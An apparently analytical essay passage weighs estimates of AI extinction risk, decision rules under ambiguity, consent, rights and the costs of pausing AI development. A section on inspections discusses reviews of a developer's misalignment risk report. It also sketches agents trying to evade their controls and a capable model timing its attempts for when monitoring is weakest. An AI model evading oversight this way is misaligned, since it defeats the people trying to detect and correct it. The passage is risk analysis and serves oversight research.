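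Grace also discusses an experiment in which a different prompt made people's extinction estimates nearly a million times lower. The researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". A 5 percent estimate reduced that much would be about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that the effect has appeared only once, and that someone who meant a tiny number would probably write 0 or 1 percent, not 5. Researchers who have thought hard about the subject also give figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. Grace still calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they are a better reason for urgent analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

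A panel of AI experts gave lower figures in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's people within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert put the chance at 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, those figures rise to 5 and 10 percent. Extinction must be less likely than such a catastrophe, since most catastrophes of that size would leave survivors.

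Some individuals are far more worried. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports Evan Hubinger's estimate, which covers the next ten years. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 percent. He says he is "not claiming precision" and that the figure reflects unresolved basic disagreements. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Scott Alexander has given figures between one in five and one in three.

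| Who | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Median 5% | "Extremely bad" outcome, if machines outperform people at every task | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Median 10% | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people, if AI progress is rapid | By 2100 |
| Hubinger, in Tom's Hardware | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No end date, but decided by actions in the next 2 to 10 years |
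| Alexander, cited by Pinker | 20 to 33% | AI causes human extinction | None stated |
| Amodei, cited by Scher and colleagues | 10 to 25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilization | None stated |

These figures cover different periods and outcomes, so they cannot be compared directly. A constant risk of 10 percent per decade would pass 50 percent after about 66 years, so Hubinger's figure and Irving's could describe the same danger over different periods. They probably don't, because Irving expects the outcome to depend on the next few years. But a reader who saw only "10 percent" and "50 percent" could not tell how much the two men disagree. Averaging the table would be worse, because it would mix extinction with disasters that most people survive.

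### Pinker and Alexander on the odds

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued since 2018 that fears of an AI doomsday are exaggerated. In the autumn of 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate, but they exchanged open letters and essays instead. In November Pinker said that the odds Alexander gives for extinction make it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and linked to a prediction market.

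The remark doesn't show that Alexander's odds are too high. Traders who bet correctly on Rubio will be paid, and they can study many earlier nominations. A trader who bet correctly on extinction could never collect, so no market can produce a comparable price for it. Pinker's comparison is better evidence that the two numbers differ in kind.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, attacks Pinker's forecasting record. Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much, and each time it did. Alexander argues that progress must level off eventually, but that nobody has a compelling reason to expect this to happen at or just below human ability. This is a strong argument against being confident that superintelligence is impossible. But it isn't about how a superintelligence would treat people, so it doesn't help anyone choose between estimates of one in five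 and one in fifty.

Pinker's more interesting objection is that an intelligent system can solve some problems and not others, and that it can learn many facts about the world only through observation and experiment. If so, an AI could not overpower everyone by thinking alone. Alexander mentions that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is strong evidence against any claim that AI has reached its ceiling, but weaker evidence against Pinker's point about experiments, because mathematicians can do most of their work without them.

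So the two men disagree mainly about what a very capable AI could do, which is why they give different odds. A story about a plane starts from given odds, so it cannot help settle what they are.

### Risk and ambiguity

Economists distinguish risk, where the odds are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. Daniel Ellsberg published the standard illustration in 1961. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn, whether the prize is for drawing a red ball or a black one.

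No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices. Preferring the first urn when betting on red suggests that under half the balls in the second are red, but preferring it when betting on black suggests that under half are black. People who make both choices are avoiding the unknown odds themselves. Russian roulette with one loaded chamber is like the first urn, while building superintelligence is more like the second, except that the total number of balls is also unknown.

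Whether ambiguity should make people more cautious depends on the rule they use to decide. Suppose that a successful launch of superintelligence is worth 1, a disaster is worth −4, and refusing to launch is worth 0. The break-even risk is then 20 percent. If people know only that the risk is between 1 and 30 percent, the expected value of launching is between +0.95 and −0.5.

Someone who treats every figure in the range as equally likely will use the average, 15.5 percent, and launch. Someone who judges each option by its worst expected value, a rule that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler made precise in 1989, will refuse, because the worst expected value is −0.5 for launching and 0 for refusing. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will launch, because launching could turn out at most 0.5 worse than refusing (if the risk is 30 percent), while refusing could turn out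 0.95 worse than launching (if the risk is 1 percent).

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a more modest rule in 1986. People should leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every estimate they take seriously. Launching does not meet that condition here, so under the rule they should keep the status quo. But the rule does not determine whether the status quo is a world without superintelligence, as supporters of a pause will say, or a world in which companies are building one, as their opponents will say.

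Even the worst-case rule favors caution only if refusing is safe. Refusing might also lead to disaster, perhaps because a careless rival launches instead. If the probability of that is between 0 and 15 percent, the worst expected value of refusing is −0.6, and launching has the better worst case. The rule also gives great influence to whoever supplies the most pessimistic estimate, since removing that one estimate can reverse the verdict.

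Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk, but he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because the stakes are so high. Ignorance is a good reason to fund research under almost any of these rules, provided the research costs little compared with the value of what it might reveal.

### Opposite analogies

In *Against Most AI Risk Analogies* (2024), the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that people regularly mistake analogies about AI for arguments. He accepts that an analogy can introduce an unfamiliar idea. But he objects that people who compare AI to an alien species, or to humans in their treatment of animals, seem to have a credible model of how AI will behave when they have none. He would prefer that they describe the behavior they expect directly and defend it.

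People with the opposite opinion can also find analogies to support it. AI systems learn from human writing, so one might compare them to children raised in a human culture. Companies select them for being helpful, so one might compare them to dogs, which people bred from wolves to be friendly. These comparisons don't show that AI will be friendly, just as the comparison with aliens doesn't show that it will be hostile.

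Barnett mainly criticizes predictions about what AI will be like. The plane comparison is about how to act on a given risk, so his criticism applies to it less directly. But opposite analogies are just as easy to produce here. People should refuse to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, but if their ship is sinking, they should board a lifeboat with a 10 percent chance of capsizing. Comparing these cases is useful because it draws attention to what happens if people refuse, but the exercise becomes useless when each side keeps adding analogies.

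### A plane whose engineers disagree

Defenders of the plane comparison have a good reply, which is that passengers do not need a crash rate to refuse to board. If half the engineers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a crash, a quarter saw none, and the rest were somewhere in between, no sensible passenger would board while the engineers disagreed.

The reply works for the plane because the break-even risk of an ordinary flight is tiny. A traveller who would reject a risk of 1 in 10,000 doesn't need to know whether the true risk is 1 percent or 50 percent. Uncertainty about the odds changes an expected-value verdict only when the break-even risk lies within the range of plausible estimates. Anyone who accepts Stuart Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year can reject superintelligence on almost every estimate in the table, and anyone who accepts Bostrom's 97 percent can build it on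 all of them. The quality of the estimates matters most to people whose limits fall between these two. Someone who would accept at most a 15 percent risk of extinction should build if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, but stop if Irving is right.

Scher and colleagues think hardly anyone should be in the middle. They write that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent and would kill millions of times fewer people. But they propose a halt that could last decades, and any long pause needs a stronger case than less burdensome precautions do.

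A critic might add that disagreement among aircraft engineers would be shocking because they share a well-tested theory of flight, whereas AI researchers disagree about most of the future. A passenger would not find it reassuring that a plane's designers had no theory of flight, and the lack of a well-tested theory in AI is not reassuring either, even though it explains why the researchers disagree.

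Expert opinions can also be useful before a long record exists. NASA engineers' estimate that about 1 in 100 space shuttle flights would end in the loss of the shuttle was roughly right, since NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The engineers had test results for the shuttle's parts and some experience of flying it, so their accuracy is better evidence for the value of inspecting the machine than for the value of polling people about it.

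### The nearest thing to an inspection

In August 2026 Anthropic published an argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Their conclusion is reassuring about those models, but the plane comparison is about later, much more capable ones.

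The inspection was also limited. The three reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

They had few probabilities to work with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, for example, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic divides the danger into several kinds of misalignment and treats each as a product of factors, most of which it rates in words such as "low" or "somewhat low". Such ratings are hard to multiply, because three "low" factors make 1 in 1,000 if "low" means one in ten, but one in a million if it means one in a hundred.

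Many of the ratings also depend on a single claim, that the models probably can't misbehave without leaving signs Anthropic would notice. If so, not having seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any. But if the claim is false, several of the low ratings are wrong at once, and the product of the ratings could be much too small.

METR had more access for its next reviews, in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. This verdict was more favorable than the one on the February edition, when METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim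 of very low risk. Readers cannot easily check the later verdict. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside it, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

### What would make the estimates better

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is too little solid evidence for inspectors to verify. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that does well on an alignment benchmark may have learned only to do well on that benchmark. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence, in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

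Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem before any large commercial reactor had melted down. In 1975 an American government study combined failure rates for pumps, valves and other parts, and estimated about one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation. The core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979, when American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 years in total. At the estimated rate, the chance of a meltdown that early was under 5 percent. The estimate may still have been right, but engineers could now check it against an actual accident.

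Developers could collect similar figures for AI. Suppose that agents try to evade their controls in one of every million tasks, that monitoring misses 1 percent of the attempts, and that one in a thousand of the missed attempts does serious damage. At a billion tasks a day, serious damage would occur about once every 100 days. Companies can count the attempts they catch and estimate how many they miss by training a model to misbehave and measuring how often monitoring catches it. This calculation would underestimate the risk if a clever model made its attempts when monitoring was weakest. Figures from this year's models also might not apply to next year's if capabilities change suddenly, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument.

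Forecasters can build a record too, by predicting smaller events. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the panel sees a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 15 percent by then. Scores on many such questions would show whose probabilities deserve attention, although a good forecaster of industrial accidents could still be wrong about extinction.

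Extinction can never have a crash rate, because no one would survive the first case to record it. But engineers calculate whether a new airliner meets its safety standard without waiting a billion flight hours, using tests of the parts and a theory of how those parts fail together. AI developers can begin the tests now, but Irving doubts that anyone will settle the theoretical disagreements before it is too late to change course.

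## Whether it matters that the risk is imposed without consent

Most people can't opt out of the risk from superintelligence the way a passenger can refuse to board a plane or a heart patient can refuse an operation. Someone who has never used a chatbot would die in a catastrophe along with the engineers who caused it.

The lack of consent strengthens the plane comparison and weakens the surgery comparison. If a sensible traveller would refuse a 10 percent chance of death, a company has even less right to impose that chance on her. But when a patient accepts a dangerous operation, her consent doesn't permit the surgeon to operate on her neighbor. A refusal also applies to other people only if they share the reasons for it. A man who is terrified of flying may stay at home, but his fear doesn't justify grounding other people's flights.

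### Starr's factor of a thousand

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at UCLA, tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it. He assumed society had found a nearly optimal balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so he could infer from accident records which risks people accept. For each activity he calculated the deaths per hour of exposure and estimated the yearly benefit per person in dollars. On his graph, voluntary activities such as skiing were about a thousand times as deadly as involuntary ones with the same benefit. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

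If the factor of a thousand held for AI, a person who would voluntarily accept a 2 percent chance of death would tolerate only a 1 in 50,000 chance of death from someone else's project.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, could not reproduce Starr's curves from his data. The involuntary curve had only four points: driving, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, but another equally reasonable method gave about $100. When Otway and Cohen fitted new curves, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. With those exponents, a thousandfold gap between the two would disappear once the benefit grew about fivefold. They agreed that choice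 and personal control matter, but called any numerical ratio speculative.

Starr's classification of activities is also questionable. He counted commercial flying as involuntary, but the plane comparison depends on passengers being free not to board.

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, with two colleagues, directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses to judge 30 activities and technologies. In half of their judgments, the participants said the present risk was too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society has already found the right balance. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* concludes from this and later surveys that people do tolerate more risk from activities they find beneficial. But familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe also affect what they will accept.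 *Rating the Risks* reports that people typically judged voluntary risks to be well known and controllable, so these features are hard to separate from choice, and Starr may have measured several of them at once.

In *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 survey online with 75 Americans. The table gives some of the participants' average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

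| | How involuntary | How controllable | How dreaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing | 1.6 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| Commercial flying | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Vaccination | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| Surgery | 4.0 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

Participants thought surgery was less voluntary than flying, presumably because illness leaves a patient with little choice. They thought vaccination was nearly as involuntary but dreaded it much less, so a lack of choice doesn't by itself make a risk frightening. Across all 30 items, the more involuntary a risk seemed, the less controllable it seemed (a correlation of −0.80). If people mainly want control, a vote on superintelligence would do little to reassure them, since each voter would be one among billions. They might care more about whether anyone could stop the project later.

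These surveys are good evidence that people dislike imposed risks, but not of how much more safety they demand when a risk is imposed. They also measure which risks people tolerate, which may differ from the risks others have a right to impose on them.

### A right not to be put at risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small a chance of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson explains why this is hard to answer. If people had a right against every risk, nobody could drive through a town without permission from everyone who lived there. But any cutoff for how small a risk must be to be allowed seems arbitrary, because people who believe in rights usually think that stealing even a penny violates them.

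An example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson makes it hard to reject the right against risk imposition altogether. A man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person, the gun doesn't fire, and the victim never finds out. He has harmed nobody, but he has surely wronged his victim. Smith adds in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that no amount of enjoyment could justify the game and that a bystander would be entitled to stop it. Stuart Russell's roulette comparison is close to Thomson's example, since he accuses companies of playing with other people's lives for private gain.

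A natural compromise is a right against high risks only. If the risk from superintelligence is 10 percent, it is more than half the risk in Russian roulette and would exceed any plausible cutoff. The compromise works less well for small risks. Smith imagines someone playing Russian roulette on a victim with a revolver picked at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in one chamber. The victim's risk is about 1 in 600,000, but the game still seems to violate his rights. A cutoff also ignores how many people are at risk. Someone who dumps poison in a river might give each of a million people downstream a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If those risks are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one person is harmed. An AI release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone could also fall below the cutoff for each person, even though Häggström calculates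 8,000 expected deaths.

David McCarthy holds that every imposed risk infringes a right, but that a good enough reason can justify the infringement. On his view, driving to work is permissible, and so is building superintelligence if the benefits are large enough and the risk small enough. Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. Making toast creates a tiny chance of a fire that kills a neighbor, and it would be odd if a wish for toast could outweigh the neighbor's rights.

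Smith proposes judging a risk partly by whether the harm would need a special explanation. If a toaster killed a neighbor, people would ask what had gone wrong with the wiring and why nobody put out the fire. A death from Russian roulette would need no such explanation, however many revolvers the player had to choose from. Smith concludes that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of someone else's actions.

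If this proposal were applied to AI, a developer's reasons for expecting to avoid a catastrophe would matter. A catastrophe would need little explanation if the developer had no reliable way to control a superintelligence and merely hoped that it would turn out friendly, but a great deal if several well-understood safeguards all had to fail first. A developer could therefore violate people's rights even if its estimate of the risk was low. The weakness of the proposal is that people who disagree about AI also disagree about what would be normal. Hunt and Yampolskiy would hardly be surprised by a catastrophe, while Pinker would think it needed a lot of explanation.

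### A fair exchange of risks

Decker argues in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who object to imposing risks can hardly avoid hypocrisy, because they endanger others whenever they drive or pass on the flu. He thinks that once they start discussing which probabilities are acceptable, they have conceded that only consequences matter.

Hansson thinks everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system that works to the exposed person's advantage. A driver endangers pedestrians and other drivers, but they are allowed to drive too, and all of them benefit from living in a society with cars. Probabilities and benefits matter, but a large total benefit isn't enough, because each person must gain from the arrangement.

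Superintelligence could pass the part of the test about advantage, depending on who receives the benefits. Suppose a woman with 40 years left to live faces a 10 percent risk of immediate death from a launch. If a successful launch would add 20 years to the lives of people who get new treatments, her life expectancy rises only if her chance of getting them is above about 22 percent. If people who get the treatments would live 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's model, a 1 in 300 chance is enough.

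Fairness is harder to achieve. Everyone would share the danger of extinction equally, but a few companies would receive most of the profits and make most of the decisions. The risk is also mostly one-way. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, but a farmer in Malawi imposes no such risk on the staff of OpenAI. A binding promise to share the medical benefits with everyone would make the arrangement fairer, as would giving other countries a say in when to launch. Compensation is the usual remedy when a risky activity goes wrong, but nobody would be alive to receive it after extinction.

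### Complaints before and after the outcome

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a theory, contractualism, in which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Contractualists usually compare the strongest complaint any one person has against each option. They disagree about whether to assess a complaint before anyone knows the outcome or afterwards.

In 2015, Johann Frick defended judging a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. In his example, a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of full health and a 0.1 percent chance of death. Frick would choose the second because it gives every child the better prospect beforehand. About a thousand children would then die, however, and each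 would lose much more than the use of a leg. In his 1998 book, Scanlon rejected the idea that a complaint counts for less when the harm was unlikely, which points towards the first vaccine.

In the AI case, the choice might be between launching now at a 10 percent risk and waiting ten years until the risk is gone. Suppose a successful launch adds 20 years to the life of everyone still alive. A 20-year-old who would otherwise live another 60 years can expect 80 if the launch is delayed, and she loses a tenth of that, or 8 years, if it happens now. An 85-year-old with five years left would die during the wait. Launching now raises her expected remaining life from 5 years to 22.5, so she loses 17.5 by waiting. If people judge complaints before the outcome is known, hers is stronger and the launch should go ahead. But if success adds only five years, she loses 4 expected years by waiting, the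 younger woman loses 6.5 by launching now, and they should wait.

Judging complaints afterwards, without discounting them for how unlikely the harm was, favors waiting in both versions. A 20-year-old killed by a failed launch would lose 80 years in the first version and 65 in the second, far more than the older woman loses by waiting. But this method would also give a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster the same weight as a one-in-ten chance, and hardly anyone could accept that for ordinary technology.

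A middle position is to discount a complaint by the chance that *somebody* will suffer the harm. This makes a big difference in Frick's example, because some children will almost certainly die although each one's risk is tiny. It makes no difference for extinction, because either everyone dies or nobody does, so each person's risk equals the chance that somebody dies.

### When nobody has asked the patient

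None of these calculations shows what people have agreed to. Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept an offer of immortality in exchange for some risk of death. Häggström expects most people to find such an offer absurd. Even if Decker is right, likely agreement doesn't count as consent in medical ethics. A surgeon must ask a conscious, competent adult before operating, even if the patient would probably say yes, and the patient may refuse for reasons the surgeon thinks are foolish.

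Consent to one medical procedure doesn't cover another. In a 1914 New York case, Mary Schloendorff said she had agreed to an examination under ether and expressly refused an operation, but the surgeon removed a tumor anyway. The court said that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault, although the hospital escaped liability because it was a charity. By the same reasoning, the hundreds of millions of people who have agreed to use chatbots have not thereby agreed to superintelligence.

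Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent if waiting would endanger her life and they know of no objection. They then consider what she would have wanted or what is in her best interests. This rule doesn't carry over to superintelligence, even for someone who thinks it is urgent, because people can be asked, and most of them have decades to live, so there is time to ask. Bostrom's models are mainly about people's interests, so they are useful to people deciding whether to accept the risk, but they are a poor substitute for asking them.

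Medicine also involves collective decisions, which resemble the AI case more closely than surgery does. A city can't fluoridate the water of only the residents who agree. In 1905 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that let towns fine adults who refused smallpox vaccination. The justification was that refusing endangered other people and that the vaccine was far safer than the disease. American rules for emergency research, introduced in 1996, allow some trials on patients too ill to consent. The patients' condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer patients a possible benefit. Researchers must also consult the community and publish the risks beforehand. A superintelligence project might meet some of these requirements, but no developer has consulted the world's population.

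### People who die waiting

If the lack of consent counts against launching superintelligence, it should also count against a pause, because a pause affects people who haven't agreed to it either. Someone with incurable cancer might want to take a large risk with superintelligence, and a treaty imposing a pause would stop anyone from building the system that could save her.

One reply is that a patient who dies of cancer during a pause in AI development is killed by the cancer, not by the pause. On this view, a company that launches a deadly AI causes deaths, while one that stops work only fails to prevent some. The reply works better for a company that stops voluntarily than for a government that makes others stop. A guard who keeps a willing doctor away from a dying patient can't excuse himself by saying that the disease killed her.

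A better reply is that a patient's consent covers only her own risk. Regulators sometimes let dying patients try unapproved drugs, partly because the person who may be harmed is also the one who hopes to benefit. But no one can take the risk of superintelligence alone. Someone who hopes to benefit from it is more like a patient in an ambulance. The driver may speed and put pedestrians at a small extra risk, which most of them would accept because they may need an ambulance themselves. But he may not drive through a crowd, even if every patient in the city wants him to hurry.

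The cancer patient's interest can justify some risk to others, but she has no right to gamble with everyone's life. How much risk it can justify depends on how many people are in her position and how much a launch would help them.

Human rights law also supports both sides. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the right to life as the legal starting point for dealing with extinction risk from AI. It also notes that UNESCO encourages governments to use AI to improve health and protect the same right. A government that paused AI and did nothing more for the sick would be protecting only part of that right. It could reduce the harm to them by paying for medical research that doesn't depend on superintelligence.

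Supporters of a pause sometimes admit these drawbacks. Scher and colleagues write that their proposed treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think that risk is greater on the present course. The people these drawbacks would affect have as much claim to a say as the people a launch would endanger.

### Why one refusal can't decide

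In medicine, informed consent normally includes the right to refuse. If all eight billion people had that right over the launch of superintelligence, one refusal would block it forever. If each person could also refuse a pause, neither a launch nor a pause would be permissible. Hansson calls the result of such vetoes "a society of stalemates".

Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would halt most technological progress. He also reports Hansson's objection to any weaker rule, that people who can't opt out haven't really given informed consent. He thinks the closest comparison in the literature is perhaps geoengineering, such as deliberately cooling the planet, because it could also have enormous effects on virtually everyone. Instead of individual vetoes, he proposes collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He adds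 that companies would need public approval even if superintelligence couldn't kill anyone, because a successful one would still disrupt every kind of work. In 2026 he suggested a more definite standard, consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so an American election could approve a project that most people elsewhere opposed. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but no institution can hold one, and many governments don't hold free elections.

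A majority also can't consent on behalf of everyone. If 60 percent of people favored a launch, about 3.2 billion people would not have agreed to it. Democracies often impose small risks on minorities, for example when they raise a speed limit, but most also protect some rights from majorities. If three of the four people in Häggström's taxi wanted to jump the bridge, the driver could let the fourth get out first. Nobody can opt out of a launch, so a smaller majority should only be able to approve a lower risk.

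If 40 percent of people wanted to launch, 40 percent wanted to pause and the rest were undecided, neither side would have a majority, so the outcome would depend on the default. Häggström would require a majority for a launch, which makes a pause the default. He can defend this by pointing out that voters could reverse a pause at the next election but not a fatal launch. Some people would die before that election, though, so a pause should need public support too, particularly if it lasts for decades.

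### Opinion polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent supported fast development without regulation. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group. Sixty percent favored outlawing AI that is smarter than humans, and 87 percent favored a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

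The two surveys are good evidence that companies don't have public permission to build superintelligence as fast as they can, but weaker evidence for a long pause. The American figure combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never build it, and those groups would disagree once there was proof. Almost anyone will also agree that a dangerous product should be "proven safe" if they aren't told what they would have to give up for the proof or how long it would take. And both surveys cover rich countries, where people are less likely to die young of a disease that better medicine could cure.

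A poll could test the disagreement between Decker and Häggström more directly. Pollsters could tell people that a launch would probably add 20 years to their lives but might kill everyone, then ask whether they would launch now, wait ten years for a safer system or never launch. The stated risk would be 0.1 percent for one group, 1 percent for another and 10 percent for a third. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. Half of each group should see the risk in a form like "1 in 1,000" or "1 in 10" instead of a percentage, because changing the form of a question and adding examples of rare events once cut people's extinction estimates nearly a millionfold. If the answers changed greatly with the wording, they would be poor evidence of what people would consent to.

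### What people would have to agree to

Ireland offers a model of more careful consent. Before its 2018 referendum on loosening restrictions on abortion, 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends hearing evidence and arguments, then published recommendations. About 66 percent of voters approved the change. Countries could hold similar assemblies on superintelligence, with members questioning both developers and their critics. The members should include sick and elderly people, who have the most to lose from a delay.

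Voters would need to approve a specific proposal. The question "Should companies build superintelligence?" is too vague, because someone might say yes at a risk of 1 in 10,000 and no at 1 in 100. A better proposal would state the highest acceptable risk, how the benefits would be shared, who would check the developers' estimates, and how long people would wait if the system failed the check. Patients can withdraw consent until the operation begins, and voters should be able to do the same if new evidence appears.

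The public might also reasonably demand more proof of safety than developers do. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines checking a revolver carefully and concluding that it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse, because much more now depends on his being right. Hansson adds that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. So a developer satisfied with its own tests can't assume that the public should be satisfied too.

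An agreement like this, approved by large majorities in most countries, would answer the complaint that companies are gambling with other people's lives without asking. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the launch will almost certainly kill everyone, because a vote doesn't make a system safer. The 2025 statement that Scher and colleagues quote calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". If voters had accepted a risk of up to 1 percent and independent evaluators then put the risk at 5 percent, the developers would no longer have permission to launch.

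## What is lost by refusing or waiting

Before voters could choose the highest risk they would accept, they would need to know what they would lose by refusing or delaying superintelligence. This question hardly comes up in the plane comparison, because a traveller who doesn't board loses only a trip.

### The price of a small risk

To compare such losses with danger, economists use the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change* gives the example of 10,000 people who would each pay €200 to lower their own risk by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay €2 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life is €2 million. The figure isn't the price of any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1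 million in 2012, and American economists often use a round $10 million.

If a traveller's life is valued at $10 million, a 1 in 10,000 risk of death costs her $1,000, so a trip worth $1,000 to her justifies a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000. An ordinary flight is far safer. At Huw Price's rough figure of one serious accident per ten million flights, the risk would cost her about a dollar even if every such accident killed everyone on board. A 10 percent risk is a thousand times her limit. If she could fly safely tomorrow and would lose only $100 by waiting, her limit for today's flight would drop to 1 in 100,000.

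The value of a statistical life applies only to small changes in risk, so we can't multiply it to conclude that a 10 percent risk costs $1 million and that anyone who expects more than $1 million worth of benefits from superintelligence should accept that risk. Most people couldn't pay $1 million to avoid a 10 percent risk, because they don't have it. Many would also refuse $1 million to accept such a risk, since money is useless to them if they die and each extra dollar does less for them if they live. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic*, a study of Covid policy, adjusts the value even for yearly death risks approaching 1 percent, which are several orders of magnitude larger than those American regulators usually consider.

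The error can be large. Suppose that on a scale where death is 0, a year of an average American's life is worth 6, and unlimited wealth would raise it only to 7. Doubling her consumption raises it to 6.5, and tripling it to about 6.67. Multiplying suggests that 60 percent more consumption for life would make up for a 10 percent risk of death. But she would need to triple her consumption, because 90 percent of 6.67 is 6. No amount of wealth could make up for a risk above one in seven.

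### Growth against extinction

This scale comes from one version of a model by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster economic growth.

In Jones's first model, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction for each year of use. Jones says he made these risks up to illustrate the trade-off. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 percent, so people should use it. As they get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable to them, and they should stop using AI when that year is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is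 as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption from the start, and they should never use the AI.

When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with the parameter γ. (Bostrom used the same letter for aversion to risking years of life.) When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, without limit. People should then use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, as on the scale from 0 to 7, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. Economists disagree about γ, but Jones considers 2 or more plausible and finds the implications of 1 unappealing.

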